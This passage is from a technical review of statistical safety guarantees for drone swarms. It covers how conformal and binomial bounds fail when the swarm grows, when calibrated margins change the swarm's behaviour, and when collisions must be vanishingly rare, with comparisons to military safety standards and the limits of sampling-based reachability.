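A bound calibrated on missions with 20 drones applies to new missions drawn from the same distribution. It does not by itself cover missions with 50 drones, which come from a different distribution. Going from 20 to 50 drones raises the number of drone pairs from 190 to 1,225. Even if the risk per pair stayed the same, a 1 percent collision probability could rise to 6.4 percent. In the same airspace, crowding would probably raise the risk per pair as well.

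Some learned controllers cope well with larger teams up to a point, but a lack of collisions at one team size does not guarantee safety at a larger one. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tested policies trained with three agents on teams of up to 20. No run with eight or fewer agents had a collision. In random layouts, the share of runs with a collision stayed below 1 percent up to 16 agents, then reached 3.3 percent at 20.

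Adding agents to a swarm can weaken some properties without affecting others. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026), the agents avoided collisions at every team size tested, but the success rate fell from 88 to 68 percent as the team grew. The first agents to arrive crowded the space around the goals, and the safety layer made the others wait outside until time ran out.

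The decline can also be abrupt. *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?* (2023) describes two phases in swarm performance as the number of robots grows. Its models also predict how long a system near the edge can perform well before it deteriorates. A 60-second simulation could therefore end before a traffic jam forms.

An analyst can cover several swarm sizes by including the number of drones in the sampling distribution, but the bound then applies to the mixture of sizes rather than to each one. If 90 percent of missions use 20 drones and 10 percent use 50, an overall failure rate of 1 percent could mean that one in ten of the 50-drone missions fails. To get a 1 percent bound at every size from 20 to 50, the analyst must test each size separately and divide β among the 31 tests. That takes 1,717 failure-free missions per size, or about 53,000 missions and 37 days of simulated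 flight in total.

Methods for grouped data do not remove this problem. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) note that coverage may fail if the new group's size is generated differently from the calibration groups' sizes. Their method allows for a mismatch in the number of observations but assumes that group size is unrelated to how the group's members behave. That assumption may be reasonable for households in a survey area, but adding drones to a swarm changes how the others fly.

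Losing drones also changes the distribution, and a damaged drone can be worse than a missing one. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a robot that worked normally except that its wheels did not turn, which held the whole swarm in place. The sampled missions should therefore include both partial faults and complete losses at realistic rates.

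When a swarm mixes drone types, a single threshold can give adequate coverage on average but poor coverage for one type. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem in performance forecasts for 50 AI software agents. One threshold for all the agents gave about 80 percent coverage on average but only 64.6 percent for the 15 most volatile. Separate thresholds raised that group's coverage to 80.4 percent.

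Cherenson and Panagou calibrate each type of robot separately and combine the guarantees with a union bound. With two types of drone, each type would get half of ε and half of β, which raises the number of missions required from 1,375 to 2,895. The number of each type in a mission must be fixed before calibration, so replacing five light drones with heavy ones requires new missions even though the swarm still has 20 drones.

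Changing the controller on some of the drones also matters. In the racing experiments, agents from the same training run avoided each other almost perfectly, but when the researchers raced each independently trained policy against copies of itself, only about 60 percent of races were completed.

A proof can cover every swarm size if it bounds the worst case for each pair of drones. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) gives such a proof for a rule-based controller. Nearby drones must stay on opposite sides of the midpoint between them, with a safety margin, and drones farther apart cannot close the gap in one time step. The proof shows that no pair ever collides, so adding pairs adds no risk, regardless of the order in which drones are lost or join. It assumes that each drone senses positions exactly, and any sensing error would require a larger margin.

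## When using the calibrated bounds changes how the swarm behaves

The guarantees so far assume that the swarm's controllers do not use the calibrated bounds. An analyst calibrates a threshold, for example 1.2 metres, and uses it to judge whether the predicted flight paths are far enough apart. A natural next step is to give the drones this threshold as a safety margin, so that each keeps an extra 1.2 metres from its neighbours' predicted positions. The drones then turn earlier and swing wider, their neighbours react to the wider turns, and the predictor is applied to manoeuvres that were rare in the calibration missions. The error exceeded in only one mission in a hundred may now be 1.6 metres instead of 1.2, and raising the margin to 1.6 metres changes the flights again.

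In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift because it comes from a change in the system's own controller rather than from an outside source, such as a mismatch between simulator and reality.

### Where the proof breaks

The conformal proof requires the calibration missions and the new mission to be exchangeable. If the swarm flew the calibration missions without a margin and flies the new one with a margin of 1.2 metres, the calibration scores come from one distribution and the new score from another. Swapping the new mission with a calibration mission then changes the joint distribution, and the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. More calibration missions do not fix this, because coverage is still zero if the margin pushes every new score above the threshold. The binomial bounds also fail, since they assume that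 sampled and future missions have the same failure probability.

A frozen policy that is only tested does not have this problem, because the threshold describes the flights without altering them. The same holds for a controller that uses a margin, provided the analyst fixes the margin before the counted missions begin. With a simulator, the analyst can therefore pick a margin by any method, freeze it, and fly 1,375 fresh missions with it switched on. If no prediction error exceeds the margin, the test certifies it at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. If the analyst plans for up to ten attempts with different margins and divides β among them, each attempt requires 1,604 missions.

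It is harder to find a margin that passes without being needlessly wide. It is harder still to guarantee safety while the margin is changing, for example when each round of calibration consists of real flights.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit repeat the cycle until it stops changing anything. The agents fly with the current margin, the analyst calibrates a new threshold on those runs, and the threshold becomes the next margin. Let q(D) be the threshold that calibration gives for a distribution D of missions, and let F(r) be the distribution that results when the agents fly with margin r. One round takes D to F(q(D)). The convergence proof assumes that neither step overreacts:

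|q(D) − q(D′)| ≤ L₁ · W(D, D′)

W(F(r), F(r′)) ≤ L₂ · |r − r′|

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If L₁ · L₂ is below 1, each round multiplies the remaining difference by at most L₁ · L₂, and the process converges to a single fixed point. With a product of 0.5, a margin that starts 80 centimetres from its final value is at most 40 centimetres away after one round and 20 after two. At the fixed point, calibrating on missions flown with margin r produces the threshold r again. Calibration missions and new missions then have the same distribution, so the ordinary guarantee applies again.

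Both assumptions are hard for a swarm to satisfy. Suppose the prediction error is 1 metre in 99 percent of missions and 5 metres in the rest. If another 0.1 percent of missions move from 1 metre to 5, the Wasserstein distance is only 4 millimetres, but the 99 percent threshold jumps by 4 metres. L₁ would then have to be at least 1,000, whereas Binny and Dixit argue that it is at most 1 under mild conditions. The second assumption requires the planner's solution to vary smoothly with the margin. In a crowded swarm, a slightly larger margin can close the gap between two drones, so the planner sends a third around them instead of between them. The experiments do not measure either constant.

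In those experiments, Binny and Dixit simulated small vehicles on a plane that started on a circle and had to cross it. A recurrent neural network predicted the other agents' positions ten steps ahead, and a conventional, non-learned controller used optimization to replan a short path at every step. Only one agent used a calibrated margin in the two-agent case, while all of them did in the three-agent case. Each round used 250 calibration runs to compute a new threshold, and the new margin was a weighted average of that threshold and the old margin, to damp oscillations. The table shows how often an agent's true position fell outside its predicted region.

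| Round | Two agents (limit 15%) | Three agents (limit 10%) | Three agents, predictor retrained each round (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 40.9% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 9.8% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 11.9% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

This shift in behavior can make the calibrated bounds too cautious or too optimistic. With two agents, bounds calibrated once on 1,000 runs were far too cautious. The agents never collided, but they sometimes blocked each other, and only 90.5 percent of runs succeeded. Four rounds of recalibration raised the success rate to 96.5 percent, with collisions in 0.5 percent of runs. With three agents, bounds calibrated once were far too optimistic and missed 40.4 percent of positions.

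After four rounds of recalibration alone, the error rate in the three-agent case was still slightly above its limit, and the success rate, 87.5 percent, was no better than with a single calibration. When Binny and Dixit ran further rounds, the margins began to drift again, which they take as a sign that the fixed point is unstable. Retraining the predictor in each round worked better, with no collisions and 97 percent success in the last round.

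Even where the process converges, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the rounds before convergence. A team that stopped after the first round with three agents and a retrained predictor would have had a nominal 90 percent region that missed 71 percent of positions. A bad round in simulation only wastes computing time, but on real drones it means a batch of unsafe flights.

### Adding an allowance for the reaction

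In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) criticize an earlier method for robots in crowds because its guarantees hold only after convergence. Their alternative makes every round safe by enlarging the threshold before the controller changes. It adapts adversarially robust conformal prediction, which was designed for data that an adversary may alter by a limited amount. In their version, the change of plan, rather than an adversary, alters the data.

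The argument compares two versions of the same mission, with identical starting positions and random disturbances but different plans for the controlled agent. Suppose switching from the old plan to the new one provably raises the mission's score by at most M. Then whenever the old version scores at most q, the new version scores at most q + M. Since the old version scores at most q in at least 99 percent of missions, the new version scores at most q + M in at least 99 percent. The two versions need not be exchangeable, and only the old one has to be flown.

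The difficulty is that M depends on the new plan, which depends on the new margin, which depends on M. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle with two sensitivity bounds, one for how far the neighbours' paths can move when the plan changes and one for how much the plan changes with the margin. Their product is κ. If rⱼ is the current margin and qⱼ the threshold measured with it, the next margin must satisfy

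rⱼ₊₁ ≥ qⱼ + κ · |rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ|

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κrⱼ) / (1 + κ) if qⱼ ≤ rⱼ

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ − κrⱼ) / (1 − κ) if qⱼ > rⱼ

With κ = 0.5, a margin of 2 metres and a measured threshold of 1.2 metres, the next margin is 1.47 metres. The extra 27 centimetres cover the error that could arise as neighbours react to the smaller margin. If the measured threshold were 2.4 metres, the margin would have to rise to 2.8 metres. The first margin must already be safe, so the process starts with a wide margin and shrinks it. Safety in each round requires only that the sensitivity bounds are correct, while the proof that the margin also converges requires κ below one third.

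A simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian used a predictor that deliberately ignored the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. Each round used 1,000 runs and aimed for 90 percent coverage. Plain recalibration, which sets the next margin to the last threshold, let coverage drop to near zero in the early rounds before it recovered. A margin calibrated once and then kept also had coverage near zero. Only the corrected margins kept coverage at the target throughout, and they settled about 44 percent wider than the margin calibrated once.

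In a second test, closer to a drone swarm, one quadcopter flew among five others whose learned policies avoided collisions. It also used a learned policy, with a safety filter on top that had a calibrated margin. With 200 runs per round and κ = 0.6, the margin fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one update and to about 1 metre after five, while coverage stayed above 90 percent. But plain recalibration and fixed margins also kept every run free of collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the five neighbours had trained among agents that all avoided collisions, so they reacted little to the changes. The correction did no harm in this test, but the results don't show that it was needed.

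The quadcopter test's guarantee is also weaker than its 90 percent target. The team calibrated a threshold for each of the five neighbours and used the largest, so that safety would hold for all five at once. But five separate 90 percent guarantees ensure only that all five stay inside their regions at least half the time. Calibrating on the largest error in each mission would have given a 90 percent guarantee for all five together.

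*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same allowance to controllers that react continuously during the mission. These controllers use a control barrier function, which is positive at safe states, and limit how fast it decreases so that it never falls below zero. If the system starts in the safe set and the new margin is at least the old threshold plus the allowance, then, with the stated confidence, the system stays in the safe set for the whole mission with probability at least 1−ε.

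The main obstacle for a long mission is the size of the allowance. The general bound on the neighbours' reaction multiplies two sums over all time steps, each calculated with the worst amplification at every step. Over a 600-step mission, if a small difference in position never grows, each sum is 600 and their product is 360,000. If it can grow by 1 percent per step, each sum is about 39,000 and the product is about 1.5 billion. The bound remains true, but no usable margin satisfies it. Short missions and systems that damp out disturbances avoid this problem.

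### Correcting the margin in flight

A third approach corrects the margin as errors appear instead of trying to predict the shift. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) does this for a self-driving car among other vehicles. A neural network forecasts the other drivers' steering and acceleration, and a simple regression model turns the network's uncertainty into a range of likely errors. After each observation, the method widens the range if the true action fell outside it and narrows it slightly otherwise. For a target error rate of 1 percent, one miss widens the range 99 times as much as one hit narrows it, so the two balance when 1 percent of observations are misses. The gap between the actual and intended error rates shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T observations, even if the data are not exchangeable.

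The method then computes a reachable tube for each vehicle from the calibrated range of actions and a known model of its motion. To cover three vehicles at once with 95 percent probability, Muthali and colleagues allow each a 1.7 percent error rate, assuming that the drivers act independently given what has already happened. A union bound would allow each 1.67 percent without that assumption. The assumption therefore gains almost nothing, and drones that meet the same gust would violate it.

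On recorded traffic from two public datasets, coverage ranged from 96.2 to 99.7 percent. The regions grew quickly, from 39 square metres after half a second to 3,713 after three seconds on one dataset. The car had no collisions in 200 planning tests, but the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the tests did not include the reactions that cause the shift.

The guarantee covers the average error rate over time, so it does not limit the chance of an error on the next mission. For example, a method that predicted an unlimited region 99 times and then an empty one would have an error rate of exactly 1 percent, but its hundredth prediction would be certain to fail. Muthali and colleagues nevertheless write their result as a probability for the next prediction, which does not follow from an average. In a swarm, the permitted errors could all occur in the few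 seconds when the drones cross paths, because the behaviour changes fastest then and the correction lags behind.

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) adjusts the collision-avoidance constraint instead of a predicted region. A loss measures how much looser the constraint was with the predictions than it would have been with perfect knowledge. The controller tightens the constraint when the loss exceeds a target and relaxes it otherwise. If the prediction errors are bounded and the controller can always find a permitted action, the average loss approaches the target or falls below it for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. Huriot and Sibai state that this bound on the average loss does not guarantee collision avoidance.

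The tests put a virtual robot among pedestrians in recorded drone footage. In one scene, the robot was in collision for 13 video frames without adaptation and for none with the strictest settings. In another, a fast-adapting controller had an average loss of −0.099, almost exactly its target of −0.1, but it was in collision for 23 frames, compared with 14 for the controller that did not adapt.

### Calibrating margins for a whole team

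In most of the work above, one agent adjusts its margin and the others respond. In a cooperating swarm, every drone uses a margin and all the margins change together. Cherenson and Panagou's Multi-Agent Interactive Conformal Prediction extends the allowance to this case.

Each type of robot has its own margin, and r is the list of these margins. In round j, the team flies a batch of missions with margins rⱼ. It then reduces each mission to one score per type, which is the order statistic described under guarantees for the whole swarm. The binomial formula then gives a threshold q for each type.

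The allowance again compares two versions of the same mission, with the same robots, starting positions and noise. For each type, the team needs a sensitivity coefficient κ such that

S(r) ≤ S(rⱼ) + κ · ‖r − rⱼ‖

where S(r) is the mission's score with margins r and ‖r − rⱼ‖ is the overall change in the margins of all types. It is enough to show this for every robot separately. If no robot's error rises by more than 10 centimetres, the second-largest error in the team cannot rise by more than 10 centimetres either. The team then looks for small new margins that satisfy, for every type,

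r ≥ q + κ · ‖r − rⱼ‖

where r on the left is that type's own margin. If no margins satisfy all the conditions, the team returns to its starting margins, which must be wide enough to be valid in every round.

The theorem covers each update, not just the end of the process. With confidence 1−β over the batch, a new mission flown with the new margins stays within them with probability at least 1−ε. This guarantee holds separately for each type and each round, so at 90 percent confidence, one false bound among ten updates would be unsurprising.

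The robots can do all this without a central computer by exchanging estimates of the threshold with their neighbours. A final check ensures that the agreed value is never below the exact one, so stopping the exchange early widens the margin but does not invalidate it. Cherenson and Panagou checked this with 40 robots that jointly computed the 182nd smallest of 200 scores, in networks where each robot had 2, 8 or 24 neighbours.

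Three simulations tested the whole method with a coverage target of 90 percent. The confidence was 95 percent for the payload task and 90 percent for the other two.

| | Carrying a payload | Flying in formation | Tracking a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in each mission | 3 light and 3 heavy drones | 3 ground vehicles and 3 drones | 5 ground vehicles and 5 drones |
| Teams | 1 | 4 (24 robots) | 4 (40 robots) |
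| Missions per round | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Rounds | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Robots that must stay within the margin | all | 2 of 3 ground vehicles, all drones | 4 of 5 of each type |
| Sensitivity coefficients | 0.106 and 0.324, derived | 9.4 and 10.3, stated | 1.6 and 11.6, stated |
| Measured coverage | 99.93% and 96.11% | above 90% for both types | above 90% for both types |
| Learned part | none | two models of disturbances | none |

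In the payload task, six drones share a load for ten seconds, and the score is the largest gap between the force a drone commands and the force it applies. Cherenson and Panagou derived the coefficients by tracking a small difference between two versions of a mission through every message exchange and time step. The coefficients were small because the drones' suspension acts like a damped spring, which makes differences die away. Paired simulations never exceeded them. The margin started at 1.5 newtons for each drone and fell to 0.159 for the light drones but only to 1.481 for the heavy ones. Using the margins reduced the average peak position error from 10.5 to 7.7 centimetres but slightly raised the typical error. Coverage was well above the target, which suggests that the margins could have been tighter.

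The formation task is the only one with a learned component. Each robot uses two models, trained beforehand and then frozen, that predict how its position and its neighbours disturb its acceleration. The score is the largest error in the predicted acceleration. A conventional controller with a control barrier function adds the margin to its obstacle-avoidance constraint. That constraint covers six fixed obstacles but not collisions between robots. The formation controller keeps the robots apart only by assigning them separate positions.

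In the same task, Cherenson and Panagou also removed the allowance by setting the coefficients to zero. Coverage fell below 90 percent after the first update, and fewer robots avoided the obstacles. Keeping the margins from the first calibration gave substantially worse results. When each robot calibrated its own margin and ignored changes in the others', the drones' coverage fell below the target after the fifth round. This last comparison is the clearest evidence that each robot's calibration must account for changes in the other robots' margins.

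In the tracking task, the robots follow fixed routes and jointly estimate a moving target's position. The margins change the estimates but not the robots' motion, so the task tests shared estimation more than collision avoidance.

The large coefficients in the second and third tasks limit how fast the margins can adapt. With a coefficient of 10, one update can close at most one eleventh of the gap between the current margin and the measured threshold. If the measured threshold is above the current margin, no new margin satisfies the condition, because every increase in the margin requires an allowance ten times as large. The team must then return to its starting margins. Cherenson and Panagou state these coefficients without deriving them, so the guarantee for both tasks depends on values the study does not prove.

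None of the three simulations uses a neural network as its controller. Proving a coefficient for the 20 drones of the running example would require bounding how strongly the network reacts to each change in its inputs, then carrying that bound through 600 steps and every neighbour's response. Paired simulations could provide an estimate, but the largest difference in a sample is not an upper limit. An analyst who can simulate the swarm with the new margin can instead certify it with 1,375 failure-free missions, without any coefficient. The allowance is most useful when missions are real flights and the swarm has to use its new margins before anyone can test them on a fresh batch.

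## What a coverage guarantee says about rare collisions

Suppose an analyst certifies a reachable tube for the 20 drones with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. The certificate means that a new mission drawn from the same distribution as the sampled ones has at least a 99 percent probability of staying inside the tube for the whole minute. It does not show how far the other missions stray from the tube or whether they end in a crash.

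### The uncovered missions

A conformal guarantee does not depend on how large the scores above the threshold are. In the earlier example with 999 calibration missions, nine scored above the threshold of 1.2 metres. If the largest of those scores were 500 metres instead of 1.3, the threshold would still be 1.2. The analyst can report the nine scores as direct evidence of how bad an uncovered mission can be, but nine missions provide little information about an outcome that happens once in 10,000.

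The uncovered missions may also share a cause. If they are exactly the missions flown in a strong crosswind, coverage is zero on days with such a wind.

A coverage guarantee gives only a crude upper limit on the average damage. If the worst possible mission costs $10 million, a failure probability of 1 percent allows an average loss of up to $100,000 per mission. A tighter limit requires separate data on how severe the failures are.

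### How many missions a very small probability takes

An operator who flies 10,000 missions a year needs a far smaller failure probability than 1 percent. If each mission has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

For an operator flying 10,000 missions a year to have only a 1 percent chance of a collision each year, the chance per mission has to be about one in a million. Under the zero-failure formula from statistical model checking, showing this at 95 percent confidence takes 2,995,731 missions without a collision, or 5.7 years of simulated flight. At a confidence of 1 − β with β = 10⁻⁶, it takes 13.8 million missions, or 26 years. Parallel computers can complete that many runs of a fast simulator, and some methods reach rare events with fewer runs. Flying 3 million real missions would take the operator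 300 years.

A test of the usual 1,375 missions cannot distinguish a fairly safe swarm from a very safe one. A swarm that collides in one mission out of 10,000 has an 87 percent chance of passing all 1,375, and one that collides in one out of a million has a 99.9 percent chance. If they pass, both receive the same 1 percent certificate. Lowering the confidence to 95 percent helps only a little, since the same missions then give a bound of 0.22 percent.

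To be likely to pass the longer test, the swarm has to be much safer than the limit requires. With a true collision probability of one in two million, it has only a 22 percent chance of flying 3 million missions without a collision. At one in ten million, the chance is 74 percent. A test planned from the start to allow one collision needs about 4.7 million missions.

### Published acceptance levels

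MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for judging hazards, gives a sense of which probabilities engineers consider acceptable. The standard, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), classes a hazard as catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It rates risk by combining a hazard's severity with its probability level. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a summary on a defence acquisition website, dates the current version to September 2023, and a supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) still uses the standard's risk levels.

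The last column of the table gives the number of failure-free missions needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below the top of each range.

| Probability level | Example range | Rating of a catastrophic hazard | Failure-free missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | none |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | 29 |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | 299 |
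| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | 2,995 |
| Improbable | below 1 in a million | Medium | 2,995,731 |

A 1 percent bound on a deadly collision therefore shows only that the hazard is no worse than "occasional", which still carries the highest risk rating. The standard allows such a hazard if an official senior enough for that rating accepts the risk.

The comparison also depends on what the probability is measured over. The 2012 standard allows several measures of exposure, including flight hours and the life of an item. The Department of Defense's earlier *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) used the life of an item in its example ranges. If a swarm flies 10,000 missions in its life, a probability of one in a million per life is equivalent to one in ten billion per mission. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability is no higher than this would take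 30 billion failure-free missions, or 57,000 years of simulated flight.

Many collisions between small drones are not catastrophic. If only one collision in 1,000 would kill someone, a collision probability of 1 in 1,000 per mission gives a one-in-a-million chance of a death per mission. Then 2,995 missions would be enough, but the analyst would need separate evidence for the proportion of collisions that are fatal, such as data on where the drones fly and what falls when two of them collide.

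The main US policy for armed swarms is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. It refers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety but gives no numerical failure rate of its own. Instead, a senior official must oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, so the 2023 requirements may change.

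### A small probability can hide a distant region

A tube with 99 percent coverage can omit an entire route that the swarm takes in 0.5 percent of missions.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* sets out three conditions that together rule out such gaps. First, every allowed start must lie in a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the starting set, which excludes sets with spikes or thin slivers. Second, the equations of motion must have a Lipschitz constant L, so that the distance between two nearby missions grows by at most a factor of e^(LT) by time T. Third, the sampling density must be at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in the starting set.

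The argument works backwards from the end of the mission. Take any state that the swarm can reach at time T. All starts within a distance of r/e^(LT) from the one that led there end within r of that state. Because the starting set has no slivers and the sampling density is not too low, a mission begins at one of those starts with probability at least

Γ = ρ · ( r / (2R·e^(LT)) )ⁿ

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. If a computed set misses less probability than Γ, it cannot miss an entire ball of radius r around a reachable state. Every reachable state then lies within r of the computed set.

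This turns a coverage figure into a distance, but the coverage has to be extremely high. If r is a tenth of R, sampling is uniform and nearby missions do not diverge at all, the set may miss at most 1 part in 160,000 in four dimensions, and at most about 1 part in 10¹⁵⁶ in the swarm's 120 dimensions. A set with 99 percent coverage may miss 1 part in 100, which is far too much in both cases.

### Sample sizes for recovering the whole set

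The same paper derives how many samples are enough. If the computed set contains every sampled end state, then with confidence 1−β every reachable state lies within r of it when

N ≥ (4ⁿ · e^(nLT) / ρ) · (R/r)ⁿ · [ ln( 8ⁿ · e^(nLT) · (R/r)ⁿ ) + ln(1/β) ]

This covers only one direction, because the computed set might also extend far beyond the reachable one. The Hausdorff distance counts errors in both directions, and for that the paper proves a lower bound. If

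N < ( e^(nLT) / 2ⁿ⁺¹ ) · (R/r)ⁿ · ln( 1/(2β) )

then for every estimation method there is some system in the family on which the Hausdorff error exceeds r with probability greater than β. The theorem requires R to be at least 4r₀ and r to be smaller than roughly half of r₀·e^(LT).

As a manageable example, suppose two drones fly in a horizontal plane without wind, and their relative motion depends only on their relative position and velocity, so n = 4. The table compares this pair with the whole swarm for R/r = 10, uniform sampling and β = 0.05. With velocities scaled to match positions, R/r = 10 could correspond to a starting set with the volume of a 5-metre ball and a target accuracy of 0.5 metres, the collision distance.

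| Growth of small differences | Bound | Pair of drones, n = 4 | Whole swarm, n = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lower | 720 | 9 × 10⁸³ |
| None | Upper | 53 million | 9 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Up to 2.7-fold (LT = 1) | Lower | 39,000 | 10¹³⁶ |
| Up to 2.7-fold (LT = 1) | Upper | 3.4 billion | 10²⁴⁷ |

The reason the numbers grow so quickly can be seen in the proof of the lower bound, which compares two starting sets, each a ball with a small hole in a different place. A method can tell them apart only if a sample lands where one of the holes might be. With no growth, each hole has a radius of about a metre, a fifth of the ball's radius, so it takes up about 1/625 of the ball's volume in four dimensions but only about one part in 10⁸⁴ in 120 dimensions.

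The lower bound is a worst case over a family of systems, so it does not mean that a particular swarm needs 10⁸³ missions. The factor e^(nLT) comes from a system that stretches equally in every direction, whereas a good flight controller damps many disturbances. For a drone model in metres and seconds, L is at least 1 per second because velocity changes position. Over 60 seconds, the formula allows differences to grow by a factor of 10²⁶, even if the controller keeps every drone on course. For a single system, the number of samples needed depends on the least likely ball of radius r around a reachable state. If one mission in a million ends in that ball, it takes on the order of a million missions to observe one that does.

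The bound also penalizes a method for including states that the swarm cannot reach. In the proof's example, the ball without a hole contains both starting sets, so it would be a safe but inaccurate answer in either case. Because a proof of safety needs only containment, the theorem does not rule out safe sets that are too large.

Experiments with simulated robot arms show the effect of dimension on a smaller scale. The arms had two, three or four links, giving four, six or eight state variables. Slopes fitted to the Hausdorff error against the number of samples imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples in four dimensions and about 65 times as many in eight.

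A search that adjusts the initial states to produce unusual end states reduced these factors to about 7 and 23, but they still depend on dimension. The samples from such a search also depend on one another, so the binomial formula does not apply to them.

### The argument over removing the probability

Dietrich and colleagues (2025) accept that an engineer may reasonably object to a guarantee with two layers of probability. They still regard such bounds as the strongest practical claim when little is known about the system, because the alternative would require enlarging the computed set until no mission could leave it.

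Their main example shows how much enlargement this could take. Let h(x) be the distance by which a mission that starts at x leaves the tube, with negative values for missions that stay inside. The starts are uniform in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and h changes by at most L when the start moves by one unit. Suppose the analyst knows that h is positive with probability at most ε. The failures could all lie in one small ball of starts, with the worst at its centre. A ball of radius s contains a fraction sᵈ of the starts, so the failures can fill a ball of radius ε^(1/d). The worst mission then leaves the tube by

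L · ε^(1/d)

The table gives this distance for L = 10 metres.

| ε | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 m | 3.2 m | 9.6 m |
| 0.000001 | 1 cm | 32 cm | 8.9 m |

A very small ε is strong evidence that no mission goes far outside the tube in two dimensions, but almost no evidence in 120, because there a ball with 96 percent of the radius holds only 1 percent of the volume. Since ε falls in proportion to 1/N at best, bringing the worst case below a distance γ takes at least about (L/γ)ᵈ samples. For γ = 1 metre, this is 100 samples in two dimensions and 10¹²⁰ in 120. Scoring each mission by one number, such as its smallest separation, does not avoid the problem. The score h is already a single number, and the rare starts where it is large are still hard to find.

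Dietrich and colleagues add that an analyst who knows L could place the starts on an even grid instead of drawing them at random. With a similar number of simulations, the grid gives a bound that involves no probability. Removing one layer of probability therefore takes about as many simulations as removing both, and they conclude that removing only one is rarely worthwhile.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* takes the opposite view of what safety requires, describing Hausdorff accuracy as "arguably necessary" for safety-critical uses. But its lower bound supports Dietrich and colleagues' finding that the number of samples needed for this accuracy grows exponentially with dimension. The newer bound also grows exponentially with the length of the mission.

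The disagreement is about whether a guarantee that can miss a distant region is good enough. Dietrich and colleagues show that sampling is an impractical way to get a stronger guarantee for a large swarm, but that does not make a 1 percent failure probability acceptable when the failure could kill someone. The newer paper shows that coverage alone cannot support a claim about every reachable state. Some safety cases may not need such a claim, since the missed region may contain no collision.

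Both arguments assume that the analyst has only samples and general limits, such as a Lipschitz constant, so neither applies to methods that use the swarm's equations. Shen and Chou's proof for six coupled quadrotors, for example, used the model directly. For rare, deadly collisions in a swarm of 20, the realistic options are therefore a much smaller ε or a proof that uses the equations for at least part of the problem. For a pair of drones, sampling alone may achieve geometric accuracy. If differences do not grow, the 53 million runs in the table are only about four times the 13.8 million needed to certify one in a million at β = 10⁻⁶.

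### Who chooses the conditions

The sampling distribution affects which parts of the reachable set the analyst sees. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* tests this on a simple two-dimensional system whose starting states fill a disc of radius 1. It compares a uniform distribution with two others whose density falls gradually to zero at the edge. All three have the same reachable set. After a million samples, one of the estimators tested had an average Hausdorff error of 0.007 with the uniform distribution, 0.06 with the second and 0.18 with the third. Coverage could still be high in the third case because missions near the edge are rare.

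Collisions are rare when missions are sampled at random, but an opponent may cause them deliberately. If the opponent learns which starting layouts make the swarm collide and forces it to launch from one of them, the failure probability for that mission can be 100 percent, even though the 1 percent bound is correct for the sampling distribution. If the opponent can make any set of conditions at most K times as likely as under that distribution, the failure probability is at most K·ε, where ε is the original bound. With ε = 0.01 and K = 50, it could reach 50 percent.

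Jamming and spoofing can create conditions absent from the samples. A jammer blocks the radio messages that tell each drone where its neighbours are, and a spoofer sends false position signals. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an earlier version of Directive 3000.09 that lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among possible causes of failure. If the sampled missions all had working radios and true positions, the guarantee does not cover a mission in which an opponent interferes with either.

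Limited tampering is easier to handle. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* replaces each sampled trajectory with all the trajectories within a chosen radius of it, then fits the reachable sets to these. The resulting bound ε covers a new mission even if an opponent shifts its trajectory by up to that radius. The bound also extends to a changed distribution. If the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is at most μ, the failure probability is at most

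ε + μ / (chosen radius)

With a radius of 1 metre, an average shift of 1 centimetre adds one percentage point to the bound on the failure rate. This increase is much too large for rare collisions, because keeping it below one in a million would require an average shift of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. If a jammer pushes the trajectories 20 metres off course in every mission, the bound exceeds 1 and carries no information. In the paper's test of a system with two state variables and a mild shift, the measured failure rates stayed below the bound.

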